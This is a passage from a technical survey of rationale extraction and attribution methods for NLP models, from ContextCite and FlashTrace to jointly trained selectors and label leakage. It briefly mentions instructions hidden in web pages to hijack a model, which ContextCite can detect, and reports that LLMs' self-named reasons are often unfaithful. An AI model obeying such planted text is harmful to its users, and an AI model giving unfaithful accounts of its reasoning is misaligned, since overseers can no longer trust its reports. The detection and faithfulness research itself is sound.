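Both rules need someone to fix the length in advance. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, let the length vary from text to text. They set a maximum N, mask the k highest-scoring words for every k up to N, and measure how far the model's output moves each time. The chosen length is

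k* = the k from 1 to N with the largest Δ(m(x), m(x∖rₖ))

where rₖ contains the k words and Δ is a measure of the difference between two sets of class probabilities. The simplest choice of Δ is the drop in the probability of the predicted class. Suppose that this probability is 0.95 for the beer sentence, falls to 0.80 without "gorgeous", to 0.30 without "lovely" as well, and then rises slightly to 0.34 when "amber" goes too. The drops are 0.15, 0.65 and 0.61, so the highlight is "lovely" and "gorgeous".

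The same comparison works for choosing between top-k and contiguous highlights, or between attribution methods. Choosing between attribution methods is useful because no method was best on every dataset. LIME, for instance, gave more comprehensive highlights than gradient-scaled attention on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, but less comprehensive ones on SST. Trying every length is slow for long texts. Increasing the length in steps of 2% of the text made the search about seven times faster on the datasets with long texts.

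The average highlight shrank from a fixed 20% of the text to 16% on SST and on a set of news articles, and from 10% to 7% on abstracts of medical trials. When the procedure chose the method, length and type of highlight for each text, comprehensiveness was 0.69 on MultiRC, compared with 0.47 for the best fixed settings, and 0.88 on the medical abstracts, compared with 0.80.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because the procedure in effect optimises comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is a fairer test because the procedure doesn't optimise it, and the best fixed settings did better on that measure on three of the four datasets. On SST they scored 0.71, against 0.60 for the fully flexible version (higher is better). The shorter highlights probably explain some of that loss.

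One of their examples is more persuasive than the averages. A medical abstract reports that one treatment did significantly better at three and six months but that there was no difference at twelve. When asked about twelve months, the model wrongly answered that there was a significant increase. The fixed-length highlight included the correct answer, that there was no difference, which can't easily explain the wrong one. The shorter highlight stopped at the words about a significant improvement, which plausibly caused the error. Both highlights scored perfectly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so these measures didn't distinguish between them.

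Highlights made from scores can also serve as training data for a new classifier, which is how a select-then-predict method called FRESH works.

### Optimising the mask directly

Instead of scoring words and then searching for a good cut-off, one can search for the mask itself. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, do this with a method called MaRC. They keep the model's weights frozen and use gradients to adjust a soft mask λ, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every word. The mask divides the text into two complementary inputs:

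x̃ = λ ⊙ x + (1 − λ) ⊙ b

x̃ᶜ = (1 − λ) ⊙ x + λ ⊙ b

The first keeps the highlighted words and replaces the others with b, a sequence of padding tokens, which models learn to ignore because programs use them to fill up short texts. The second input keeps everything except the highlight. Writing L for the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the class in question, MaRC minimises

−L(x̃) + L(x̃ᶜ) + A · (mean of λ)² − B · (mean of log σ)

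The first term rewards a highlight that supports the class by itself, and the second penalises any evidence left outside it. The third term, weighted by A, keeps the highlight short.

The last term favours connected phrases. MaRC doesn't adjust each λₜ separately but computes it from weights that spread to neighbouring words:

λₜ = sigmoid(Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−(i − t)²/σᵢ))

where sigmoid is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If σᵢ is 4, a word passes 78% of its weight to each neighbour and 37% to the words two places away. If σᵢ is 0.25, the neighbours get less than 2%. The objective favours large values of σ but allows small ones where a sharp boundary fits the model's behaviour better. Brinner and Zarrieß want connected phrases because the word "good" means something else after "not", and a reader needs the context even to see that there is no "not".

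They tested MaRC on a BERT classifier for the film reviews of Zaidan and colleagues, using the more extensive human highlights that DeYoung and colleagues had added. MaRC's highlights agreed with the human ones better than those of any other method they tried. One measure counts a human-marked phrase as found if the words it shares with a phrase the method highlighted make up more than half of the words covered by either phrase. The score penalizes both missed phrases and false ones. MaRC scored 0.163 and the next-best method 0.125, so even MaRC found few phrases with roughly the right boundaries.

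In the faithfulness tests, MaRC scored 0.028 on sufficiency, where lower is better, and 0.518 on comprehensiveness. Only Shapley value sampling beat it on both, with −0.015 and 0.728. That method adds the words of a text one by one in random order, records how much each changes the output, and averages over many orders. Brinner and Zarrieß find its success unsurprising because it so closely resembles the tests. MaRC's scores are unsurprising for the same reason, since its first two terms closely resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Removing the second term lowered comprehensiveness to 0.304.

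Highlighting one text takes two to three minutes with BERT, a small model by current standards, because the search runs the model hundreds of times. The model also limits the results. If a classifier relies on odd words, a good mask will show those words, however smooth its boundaries.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

The methods so far explain a single output, such as a class. A language model's answer may run to hundreds of tokens and draw on a prompt of many pages. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea behind LIME to these longer texts by removing whole sentences from the prompt. It aims to find the sentences that caused a statement, which aren't always the ones that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a search for supporting evidence may return nothing, while a search for causes should return the misread sentence.

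ContextCite begins with an answer R that the model has already given to a question Q, using a context C of d sentences. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random list v of d ones and zeros, and delete the sentences with a zero.
2. Run the model on what remains and compute f(v), the probability that it would write exactly the same answer R.
3. Convert f(v) to log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))], which can take any value and so suits a linear formula better than a probability does.
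4. Repeat, then fit w₀ + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d to the results, with a penalty on the total size of the weights.

The weight of a sentence is its attribution score. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which is suitable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also reduces the number of runs needed. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, so leave-one-out would need 98 runs, but 32 were enough for an accurate fit. Two sentences were mainly responsible, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. To explain a single sentence of a longer answer, the method uses the probability of that sentence given the text before it.

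Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that need several documents, and news summaries. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in the answer's probability. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random groups of sentences. With only 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention and a measure of similarity in meaning. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, which is another reason to check raw attention weights on the particular model before relying on them.

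Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the top-scoring sentences instead of the full context. The scores can also help find instructions that someone has hidden in a web page to hijack a model that reads it. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source in more than 95% of successful attacks of this kind.

### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

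Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes it harder to find the influential words in the input. The final answer depends most directly on the last steps of the reasoning, which the model wrote itself. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen-3 8B on a task that requires finding several facts scattered through a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the total attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. Of the tokens known to contain the needed facts, the share that ranked in the top tenth of the input by attribution score fell from 26% to below 10%.

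Highlighting the last line of reasoning rarely helps a reader find which part of the original document the answer came from, even though the highlight isn't wrong. One could attribute the answer to the reasoning and then attribute each token of the reasoning to the input, but this takes far too long for long outputs. According to Pan and colleagues, integrated gradients can take more than ten hours to explain a single output of 5,000 tokens.

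Their method, FlashTrace, saves time by treating a span of output as one target. It builds on earlier methods that follow vectors through the network's layers. In a given layer, let Y be the sum of the vectors at all positions in the target span, and let Z be the part of that sum that came from one earlier token. The token's score in that layer is

max(0, ‖Y‖ − ‖Y − Z‖)

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is the amount by which the total would shrink without the token's contribution. In an attention head, a token contributes the same vector to every later position, multiplied by a different attention weight each time. FlashTrace can therefore add up the weights first and do the expensive vector calculation only once per token, however long the span is.

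It then traces the influence back through the reasoning. The first pass explains the final answer and divides the credit between the input and the reasoning. The second pass explains the reasoning, counting each of its tokens in proportion to the credit it received in the first. With one such extra pass, which Pan and colleagues found sufficient, the final score of an input token is

w = w⁽⁰⁾ + ρ · w⁽¹⁾

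where w⁽⁰⁾ and w⁽¹⁾ are its scores in the two passes and ρ is the share of credit that the reasoning received in the first. Suppose the reasoning received 90% and a name in the document only 0.02. If the name scores 0.30 in the second pass, its final score is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.29.

FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a span of 5,000 tokens, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. The extra pass helped most on puzzles in which the model has to follow a value from one variable to another, where FlashTrace recovered between 51% and 76% of the relevant tokens and no other method exceeded 26%. On simple retrieval the advantage was small, and when the model had to find eight facts at once, the recovery rate was only 7.5%. On competition mathematics, where nobody planted the relevant facts in advance, FlashTrace slightly beat the best alternative on one deletion test (0.348 against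 0.354, lower being better) and was more clearly ahead on another (0.446 against 0.490).

Pan and colleagues note that their score measures how much of a token's information reaches the target, not its causal effect, and they rely on the deletion tests to show that the two are correlated. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a causal effect, namely how the probability of a fixed response would change if parts of the context were masked. It scores each token by multiplying the change in the token's vector under masking by a slope calculated backwards through the network, an approach that builds on gradient times input. Unlike FlashTrace's scores, these can be negative, which can indicate that a passage made the response less likely. On tasks that hide a fact in a long text, DeltaTrace recovered 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace.

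Researchers still apply older methods to a model's reasoning. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* sums integrated gradients over segments of the reasoning to find those that influence the answer, because only a small part of a long chain contributes much and training a model on the rest can make the model worse.

### Asking the model to quote its reasons

A user without access to a model's weights can ask the model which words in the input influenced its answer. The reply is a rationale if the words it lists come from the input. But the model generates this list by predicting likely words, as it does any other text, and the list may not match the computation that produced the answer.

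In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared such lists with attribution scores. They tested five language models, but the attribution scores cover only the three whose weights are public, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The other two were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither (e-SNLI), judged whether a piece of evidence supports a claim (FEVER), and identified a person's medical profession from a short biography (MedicalBios).

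To measure plausibility, Fayyaz and colleagues compared the words with human highlights using the F1 score, which is high only if a highlight contains most of the words that people marked and few others. GPT-4 Turbo's lists agreed best with people, scoring 52.5 on e-SNLI, 43.2 on FEVER and 60.8 on MedicalBios. The best attribution method beat the model's own list in five of nine combinations of open model and dataset, and in seven of nine after the models were fine-tuned on each task. The open models' lists did particularly badly on FEVER, scoring between 20.9 and 28.8 before fine-tuning, while words chosen at random scored 33.9.

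To measure faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the chosen words and counted how often the model's answer changed. On e-SNLI, masking every word of the input at first changed none of the answers of Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B was one of three models that answered in more than 80% of cases that the second sentence follows from the first. When a model gives the same answer almost regardless of the input, no highlight can pass the test, so a low score doesn't show that the highlight is bad. The researchers suspect that this explains why earlier studies found that faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks. Some of those studies left out the examples that a model got wrong, which can be more than half of a dataset.

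Fine-tuning mostly cured the problem. The percentages of changed answers on e-SNLI were then:

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own list | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Best attribution method | 50.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Human highlight | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Random words | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| All words | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

For two of the three models, masking the words the model itself listed changed fewer answers than masking random ones. This may be partly because the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask. The best attribution method also did better than the model's list on the other two datasets, though by smaller margins.

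These results are for the fine-tuned models, which people wouldn't normally ask for an explanation. MedicalBios allows a comparison without fine-tuning, because the models were already 83% to 90% accurate on it. There, the best gradient method changed more answers than the model's own list for Mistral-7B (30.3% against 19.3%) and Llama-2-7B (37.4% against 20.6%). For Llama-3-8B, the model's list changed more (36.9% against 28.8%). Fayyaz and colleagues expect that larger models, which follow instructions better, might name their reasons more faithfully, but their faithfulness results include no model with more than eight billion weights.

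## Training a selector and a predictor together

A select-then-predict model chooses words from the input before it predicts. The selector is the hard part to train because the training data contain ratings but no highlighted words, and because ordinary gradients can't pass through the all-or-nothing choice to keep or drop a word.

### One cost for both networks

The selector that Lei and colleagues built outputs a probability qₜ of keeping each word, and the training procedure draws masks at random from these probabilities. In the simpler of two versions the choices are independent, so the probability of a whole mask is

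P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x) × … × P(hₙ | x)

where P(hₜ | x) is qₜ if the mask keeps word t and 1 − qₜ if it doesn't. With two words and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the mask (1, 0) has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The selector is a recurrent network that reads in both directions, so each qₜ depends on the surrounding words. In the other version it also depends on the choices already made for earlier words, which makes it easier to select whole phrases.

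The predictor receives the kept words and predicts a rating on a scale from 0 to 1. If y is the reviewer's actual rating, the cost of a mask is

cost = (p(h ⊙ x) − y)² + λ₁ Σ hₜ + λ₂ Σ |hₜ − hₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second adds λ₁ for every word kept. The third adds λ₂ every time the mask switches between zero and one, so keeping a phrase of any length in the middle of a review adds 2λ₂, the same as keeping a single word there.

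For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ and tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004. With λ₁ at 0.0003, the six words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" cost

6 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.003

Six isolated words from different parts of the review cost

6 × 0.0003 + 12 × 0.0006 = 0.009

The difference is large enough to matter. Keeping all of the roughly 145 words in an average review would add a penalty of about 0.044, while a network that read the full reviews had an average squared error of 0.0087.

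Training minimises the expected cost, which is the average over all possible masks, weighted by their probabilities. A review of 145 words has about 4 × 10⁴³ masks, so nobody can compute this average exactly. For the predictor this is a minor problem, because one can draw a mask and compute the gradient of its cost in the usual way. The selector is harder to train. A small change to its weights θ doesn't alter the cost of a given mask, only the chance of drawing that mask. Lei and colleagues therefore rewrite the gradient of the expected cost:

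Σ cost(h) · ∂P(h | x)/∂θ = Σ P(h | x) · cost(h) · ∂log P(h | x)/∂θ

Both sums run over all masks, and the two sides are equal because the derivative of log P is the derivative of P, divided by P. The right-hand side is again an average over masks drawn from the selector, so a few random masks are enough to estimate it. Researchers call this estimator REINFORCE.

A selector that only decides whether to keep the word "amber" shows why the estimator works and why it is noisy. Let the probability of keeping the word be q = sigmoid(θ), currently 0.5, and let the loss be 0.01 with the word and 0.05 without it. The derivative of the log probability is 1 − q = 0.5 for keeping the word and −q = −0.5 for dropping it. A random draw gives an estimate of either 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 or 0.05 × (−0.5) = −0.025. The average is −0.010, which is the exact gradient. Training moves θ against the gradient, so the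 selector learns to keep "amber" more often. But half of the draws, those that keep the word, move θ the wrong way. The noise is much worse in a real review, where a single loss is used to update about 145 decisions at once, regardless of which ones caused it.

### Beer reviews and forum questions

Lei and colleagues needed training reviews whose aspect ratings were less correlated, so for each aspect they fitted a linear regression that predicted its rating from the reviewer's other four ratings, and they kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. That left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, out of 1.58 million. They didn't test the taste ratings, whose correlation with the overall rating was still above 50%. The results therefore come from data in which words about one aspect predict the rating of another unusually poorly.

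The table gives the percentage of selected words that were in sentences about the right aspect. All the methods selected 13% or 14% of the words for look and 7% for the other two aspects.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector, independent choices | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector, linked choices | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

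The selector did best on every aspect, and linking the choices helped only slightly. Its early selections were poor, and precision rose only after several passes through the data. Precision is a lenient measure here because it counts any word in the right sentence as correct, even "the", and doesn't penalise a selector for missing a relevant phrase.

The second experiment used questions from AskUbuntu, a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. The predictor turns the selected words into a vector, and the model searches for earlier questions with similar vectors. A good rationale should keep only the words that show what the question is about. Lei and colleagues scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 100 if all the truly similar questions rank above the others.

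The test score was 53.0 with the full body of each question. The best selector reached 55.6 with about a third of the words, and 54.6 with 12%. Titles alone reached 60.0, which Lei and colleagues treat as an upper limit because the person asking has already summarised the problem there. The test result is somewhat disappointing, since the selector and the titles had both scored 56.5 on the questions used for tuning. The gain over the full body also depended on the type of selector. One that chose each word independently scored only 52.6 with a fifth of the words. The selections often included error messages, which was unexpected but sensible, because error messages rarely appear in titles but are very useful for finding other people with the same problem.

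### Getting gradients through the selection

Later methods keep the two networks but replace the noisy estimator. They draw a random number from a fixed distribution, then calculate the mask from that number and the selector's output. The randomness no longer depends on the selector's weights, so gradients can pass back through the calculation as long as it has no sudden jumps.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, do this with a distribution they call HardKuma. For each word the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which determine the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution, a flexible distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. That range excludes exactly 0 and exactly 1, the two values a mask needs. They therefore stretch it slightly beyond both ends and cut off the excess. With the range they use for illustration,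 from −0.1 to 1.1, the steps are:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which follows the Kumaraswamy distribution.
3. Stretch it: v = −0.1 + 1.2k.
4. Cut it off: h = min(1, max(0, v)).

If a and b are both 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives v = −0.06 and h = 0, which drops the word. A draw of 0.9 gives v = 1.08 and h = 1. A draw of 0.5 gives h = 0.575, and the predictor then receives the word's vector multiplied by 0.575. About 16% of draws give exactly zero, 21% give exactly one, and the rest fall in between. Only the in-between draws let the prediction error train the selector, because a slight change in a or b doesn't change h when it has been cut off at 0 or 1.

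At test time, the model assigns each word zero, one, or an intermediate value, whichever is most likely. A highlighted word may therefore reach the predictor at partial strength, but a highlight that marks words only as "selected" or "not selected" does not show this.

HardKuma also makes length easier to control. The probability that a word gets a zero has an exact formula, so one can compute the expected number of selected words,

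Σ [1 − P(hₜ = 0)]

and the expected number of switches, and adjust the selector's weights to change them. The user sets a target, such as 13% of the text, and the training procedure adjusts the penalty's weight until the selector meets it. Lei and colleagues had to find a suitable weight by trial and error. Bastings and colleagues tried automatic adjustment with the older estimator too, but training became unstable and the selector sometimes kept every word.

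On the beer reviews, HardKuma reached a precision of 98.1% for look, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. Bastings and colleagues' own version of the earlier model reached 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% when selecting the same amounts of text. On SST, which has five classes from very negative to very positive, HardKuma classified 45.84% of the test sentences correctly using about 40% of the words. The earlier model reached 42.22%, and a network given every word reached 47.4%. Many of the words HardKuma dropped had neutral sentiment. Bastings and colleagues also used HardKuma in place of ordinary attention between two sentences. This left 8.5% of the attention weights above zero, and accuracy on SNLI fell from 86.5% to 85.5%.

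The more common solution today is the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, developed for discrete choices in general. For a word with probability q of being kept, it compares log q + g₁ with log(1 − q) + g₀, where g₁ and g₀ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, computed as −log(−log u). If the first sum is larger, the word stays. This rule keeps the word with a probability of exactly q. Picking the larger of two numbers is a sudden jump, however, so the method also computes a smooth version:

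y = sigmoid([log q + g₁ − log(1 − q) − g₀] / τ)

The predictor receives the hard choice of zero or one, but the procedure computes the gradients as if the choice had been y.

Suppose q is 0.7 and the random numbers are g₁ = 0.2 and g₀ = 0.5. The sums are −0.16 and −0.70. The first is larger, so the word stays and the predictor receives it at full strength. The gradient is computed from the smooth version, whose value is 0.63 when the temperature τ is 1 and 0.996 when τ is 0.1. A low temperature brings the smooth value close to the hard one, so the gradient has less bias. But it makes the gradient tiny for most draws and very large when the two sums are nearly equal. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes this trade-off as low bias but high variance. Jang and colleagues recommend starting with a high temperature and gradually lowering it.

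In one of their tests, networks with 200 binary units predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. The error was 72.0 with REINFORCE and 59.3 with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. Another straight-through method, which treats the choice as if it were its own probability, did about as well, with an error of 58.9. For binary choices like those in a mask, the main gain seems to come from having any gradient through the selection.

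Researchers soon adopted the technique for rationales. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used Gumbel sampling in Lei and colleagues' model to make training faster and more stable, and *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes this sampling as how the model works in practice. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026), which trains small rationale models to imitate larger ones, uses the straight-through version and penalises the squared difference between a rationale's length and a target length.

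### Training the parts separately

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid the problem of discrete selection by not training the two networks together. Their method, FRESH, works in three stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and compute attribution scores for its predictions.
2. Turn the scores into masks, for instance by keeping the top 20% of words, and train an extractor to predict these masks.
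3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the extracted snippets alone.

FRESH explains the final classifier, which receives only the snippets, so the attribution scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier. Bad scores make the final classifier less accurate, but it still uses only the text in the snippet. The extractor in the second stage is optional. Training one on the masks didn't improve the results, so the main experiments apply the scores directly. An extractor is useful when some human highlights are available, since it can learn from them as well. Training it on highlights too slightly improved the results on Evidence Inference, a set of medical abstracts, but not on MultiRC.

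Jain and colleagues used BERT or a closely related model for every method and repeated each experiment with five random starting points. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the classes, with the lowest and highest of the five runs in brackets. All the methods use top-k selection, and FRESH selects by attention score.

| Data and share of text kept | Full text | Joint, REINFORCE | Joint, HardKuma | FRESH |
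|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.59 (0.58–0.61) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| AG News, 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.72 (0.19–0.80) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Evidence Inference, 10% | 0.73 | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) |
| Film reviews, 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | not tested | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| MultiRC, 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |

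The range of scores across runs matters at least as much as the average. On SST, which had two classes here, the joint method's worst run was no better than guessing and its best run beat FRESH, whose scores varied by only two points. The joint method matched FRESH on AG News, a set of short news articles, and on MultiRC, although FRESH did better on MultiRC (0.66) when it used gradient scores. The joint method also needed a search over 20 combinations of penalty weights for each dataset, and another search for each new length.

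The comparison is somewhat unfair to the joint methods. Both tended to select either the entire text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the methods' selections to the required length at test time. A predictor trained on nearly whole texts may then have received only a fifth of a text. Jain and colleagues also trained only the top two layers of each transformer, and they note that blanking out word vectors may be particularly harmful then. HardKuma's good results came from recurrent networks. The table is strong evidence that joint training is hard to get right with transformers, but weaker evidence about how well it could work.

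FRESH has the same limitation as other select-then-predict models, in that its first classifier may score a snippet highly because of words outside it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't readily show why it selected a snippet or how the final classifier used it.

### Training a full-text model to match its highlights

Both approaches so far restrict what the predictor can read, which usually lowers its accuracy somewhat. UNIREX, by Chan and colleagues, lets the predictor read the whole input. A separate extractor scores the words, and training rewards the predictor if its output changes when the top-scoring words are removed and stays about the same when only those words are kept.

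Write CE(x) for the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct class for text x, and r for the highlighted words. The two faithfulness losses are

comprehensiveness loss = max(−M, CE(x) − CE(x∖r)) + M

sufficiency loss = max(−M, CE(r) − CE(x)) + M

where M is a margin, which can differ between the two. In the earlier beer example, the probability of the correct class was 0.90 for the full review and 0.35 without the colour phrase. CE is then 0.11 and 1.05, the difference is −0.94, and with a margin of 1 the comprehensiveness loss is 0.06. If the probability without the phrase fell to 0.30, the loss would be zero, and making deletion more damaging would bring no further benefit. Without the margin, the predictor could lower its loss indefinitely by getting worse on damaged texts. Training adds these losses, averaged over several highlight lengths, to the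 ordinary classification loss. If human highlights are available, a further term penalises the extractor for disagreeing with them.

Gradients also can't pass through the step that chooses the top-scoring words, so by default the faithfulness losses train the predictor but not the extractor. UNIREX therefore makes highlights faithful mainly by changing the predictor to fit them. In one version, however, the predictor and the extractor share most of their network, so training one also affects the other.

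Chan and colleagues showed how far a predictor can adapt by training it on SST with several kinds of highlights, including random ones and reversed human ones, which prioritize the words people left unmarked.

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ordinary training | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
| Random | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1% |
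| Human | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8% |
| Reverse of human | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |
| Learned, separate networks | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |
| Learned, shared network | 0.302 | 0.113 | 93.7% |

After this training, even random highlights had higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients did in an ordinary model, and the reversed human highlights scored as well as the human ones. A predictor can probably get part of this score just by becoming less confident whenever words are missing. Good sufficiency is harder to get this way, and the random and reversed highlights did worst on that measure. The learned highlights did well on both measures with almost no loss of accuracy, which is an advantage over select-then-predict models. But the comprehensiveness scores alone are poor evidence that the extractor found the right words.

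Chan and colleagues summarise their results with a composite score that weights faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy equally. They rescale each measure so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. UNIREX beat the strongest alternatives by an average of 32.9% on this score over five datasets. Among methods that used no human highlights, its lead was 9.2%. These percentages depend on which methods are in the comparison, and the faithfulness part uses the same two measures that UNIREX trains on.

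Two other results are less open to that objection. When only 0.5% of the training sentences had human highlights, the extractor's scores agreed with people at about 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 when every sentence had them. Highlights can also be faithful to a model that is usually wrong. A model trained on SST was nearly useless at detecting hate speech in posts from a white supremacist forum (an F1 score of about 10 out of 100), but its faithfulness scores there remained fairly good, with a comprehensiveness of 0.167 and a sufficiency of 0.115.

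*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) extends UNIREX so that the faithfulness losses also train the extractor. The method selects the top-scoring words twice, once from the current scores and once after shifting the scores according to the gradient of the loss. It then uses the difference between the two selections as an approximate gradient. REFER improved on the best earlier composite score by 11% on e-SNLI and by 3% on CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions.

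### Adding concepts between the highlight and the label

A highlight shows where the evidence is but not how the model interpreted it. Concept bottleneck models predict from a short list of concepts that people can understand, such as food, service and noise level for a restaurant review, but they don't usually show which words indicated each concept. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) combined highlights and concepts in a model called ConRAT. According to *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), ConRAT's training includes constraints on the concepts and a procedure for pruning them.

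*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLARITY, a model that selects a connected span of text, converts the span into a list of concept scores between 0 and 1, and predicts the label from those scores. Besides the classification error, the training loss penalises breaks in the span, long spans, large numbers of active concepts, and concepts that resemble each other. A user can test a concept's influence directly by setting its score to 0 or 1 and seeing how the prediction changes.

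The additional steps lowered accuracy only slightly. With BERT, CLARITY scored 90.8% on AG News and 96.2% on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, while an ordinary BERT classifier scored 91.0% and 96.2%. Using 10 concepts instead of the usual number lowered accuracy by 3.2%, and using more than 50 improved it little. Training took up to 3.5 times as long. With larger networks, the highlights became less consistent between training runs.

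CLARITY's explanations are less clear than its design suggests. Its concepts aren't defined in advance, so a person has to work out afterwards what each one means. Bailleux and colleagues found that the concepts worked collectively rather than as separate features, and that one was highly active for every attribute of a restaurant, perhaps because it represented general sentiment. On SST-2, the two-class version of SST, highlights averaged about 16 tokens and sentences average about 17 words, so the highlight must often have covered most of the sentence.

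CLARITY's label can also depend on more than the highlighted words and the concepts. The model computes the concepts from the vectors of the selected tokens, which already contain information from the rest of the text. An optional connection also lets the final classifier use the encoder's output, bypassing the concepts. Bailleux and colleagues can switch this connection off when they test a concept's effect, but predictions that use it don't depend on the concepts alone.

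## How jointly trained selectors go wrong, and the repairs

Joint training rewards a selector and a predictor for accurate predictions, even if the selected words mean nothing. Suppose a selector passes on a single full stop whenever a beer review is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The predictor learns the code and is right every time. The highlights are as short as possible and fully determine the prediction, but they contain no information about the beer. Researchers call this failure label leakage, degeneration or encoding, though the terms differ slightly in meaning.

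Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an example of this in practice in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, which they acknowledge is cherry-picked. A model of the kind Lei and colleagues introduced correctly predicts that a reviewer liked a beer's appearance, but it selects only a full stop as its rationale and leaves out the reviewer's description of a "murky, semi-opaque honey" colour.

### Predictions encoded in the selection

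A masked text carries information through the selected words and through the selector's choice of those words. A selector that keeps one word of a 145-word review has 145 options, and two of them are enough to signal one of two classes. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that the best solution under the joint objective never selects more than one input feature (a word or pixel) if the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and training penalizes every selected feature. If the label is uncertain, different masks can represent different probabilities.

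Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with L2X, a jointly trained method, on images of handwritten digits. L2X classified 96.0% of the images correctly from one pixel each. To test whether those pixels were informative in themselves, they trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on images with each pixel masked at random with probability one half. EVAL-X never trained on the selector's choices, so it couldn't have learned the selector's code. It classified only 11.4% of the images correctly from L2X's pixels, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

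Their repair, REAL-X, applies the same idea to training. The predictor learns only from random selections, and the selector learns to choose features that help this predictor. A private code doesn't help the selector because the predictor never learns it. On the digits, REAL-X's own accuracy was 93.8%, and EVAL-X's accuracy on REAL-X's selections was 86.7%. The EVAL-X check favours REAL-X somewhat, since both train their predictors in the same way. Two radiologists provided a more independent check by ranking the highlights of four methods on 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next-best method had 2.29. None of these experiments used text.

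Leakage can also occur when the selected features are relevant. For a patient with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, which indicates heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to the risk of death. A selector can read the troponin result, then give the predictor only the appropriate image and leave out the blood test. Jethani and colleagues proved that this omission scores better under the joint objective. On three artificial datasets where one feature, like troponin, determined which others were informative, REAL-X always selected that feature, while three jointly trained methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time.

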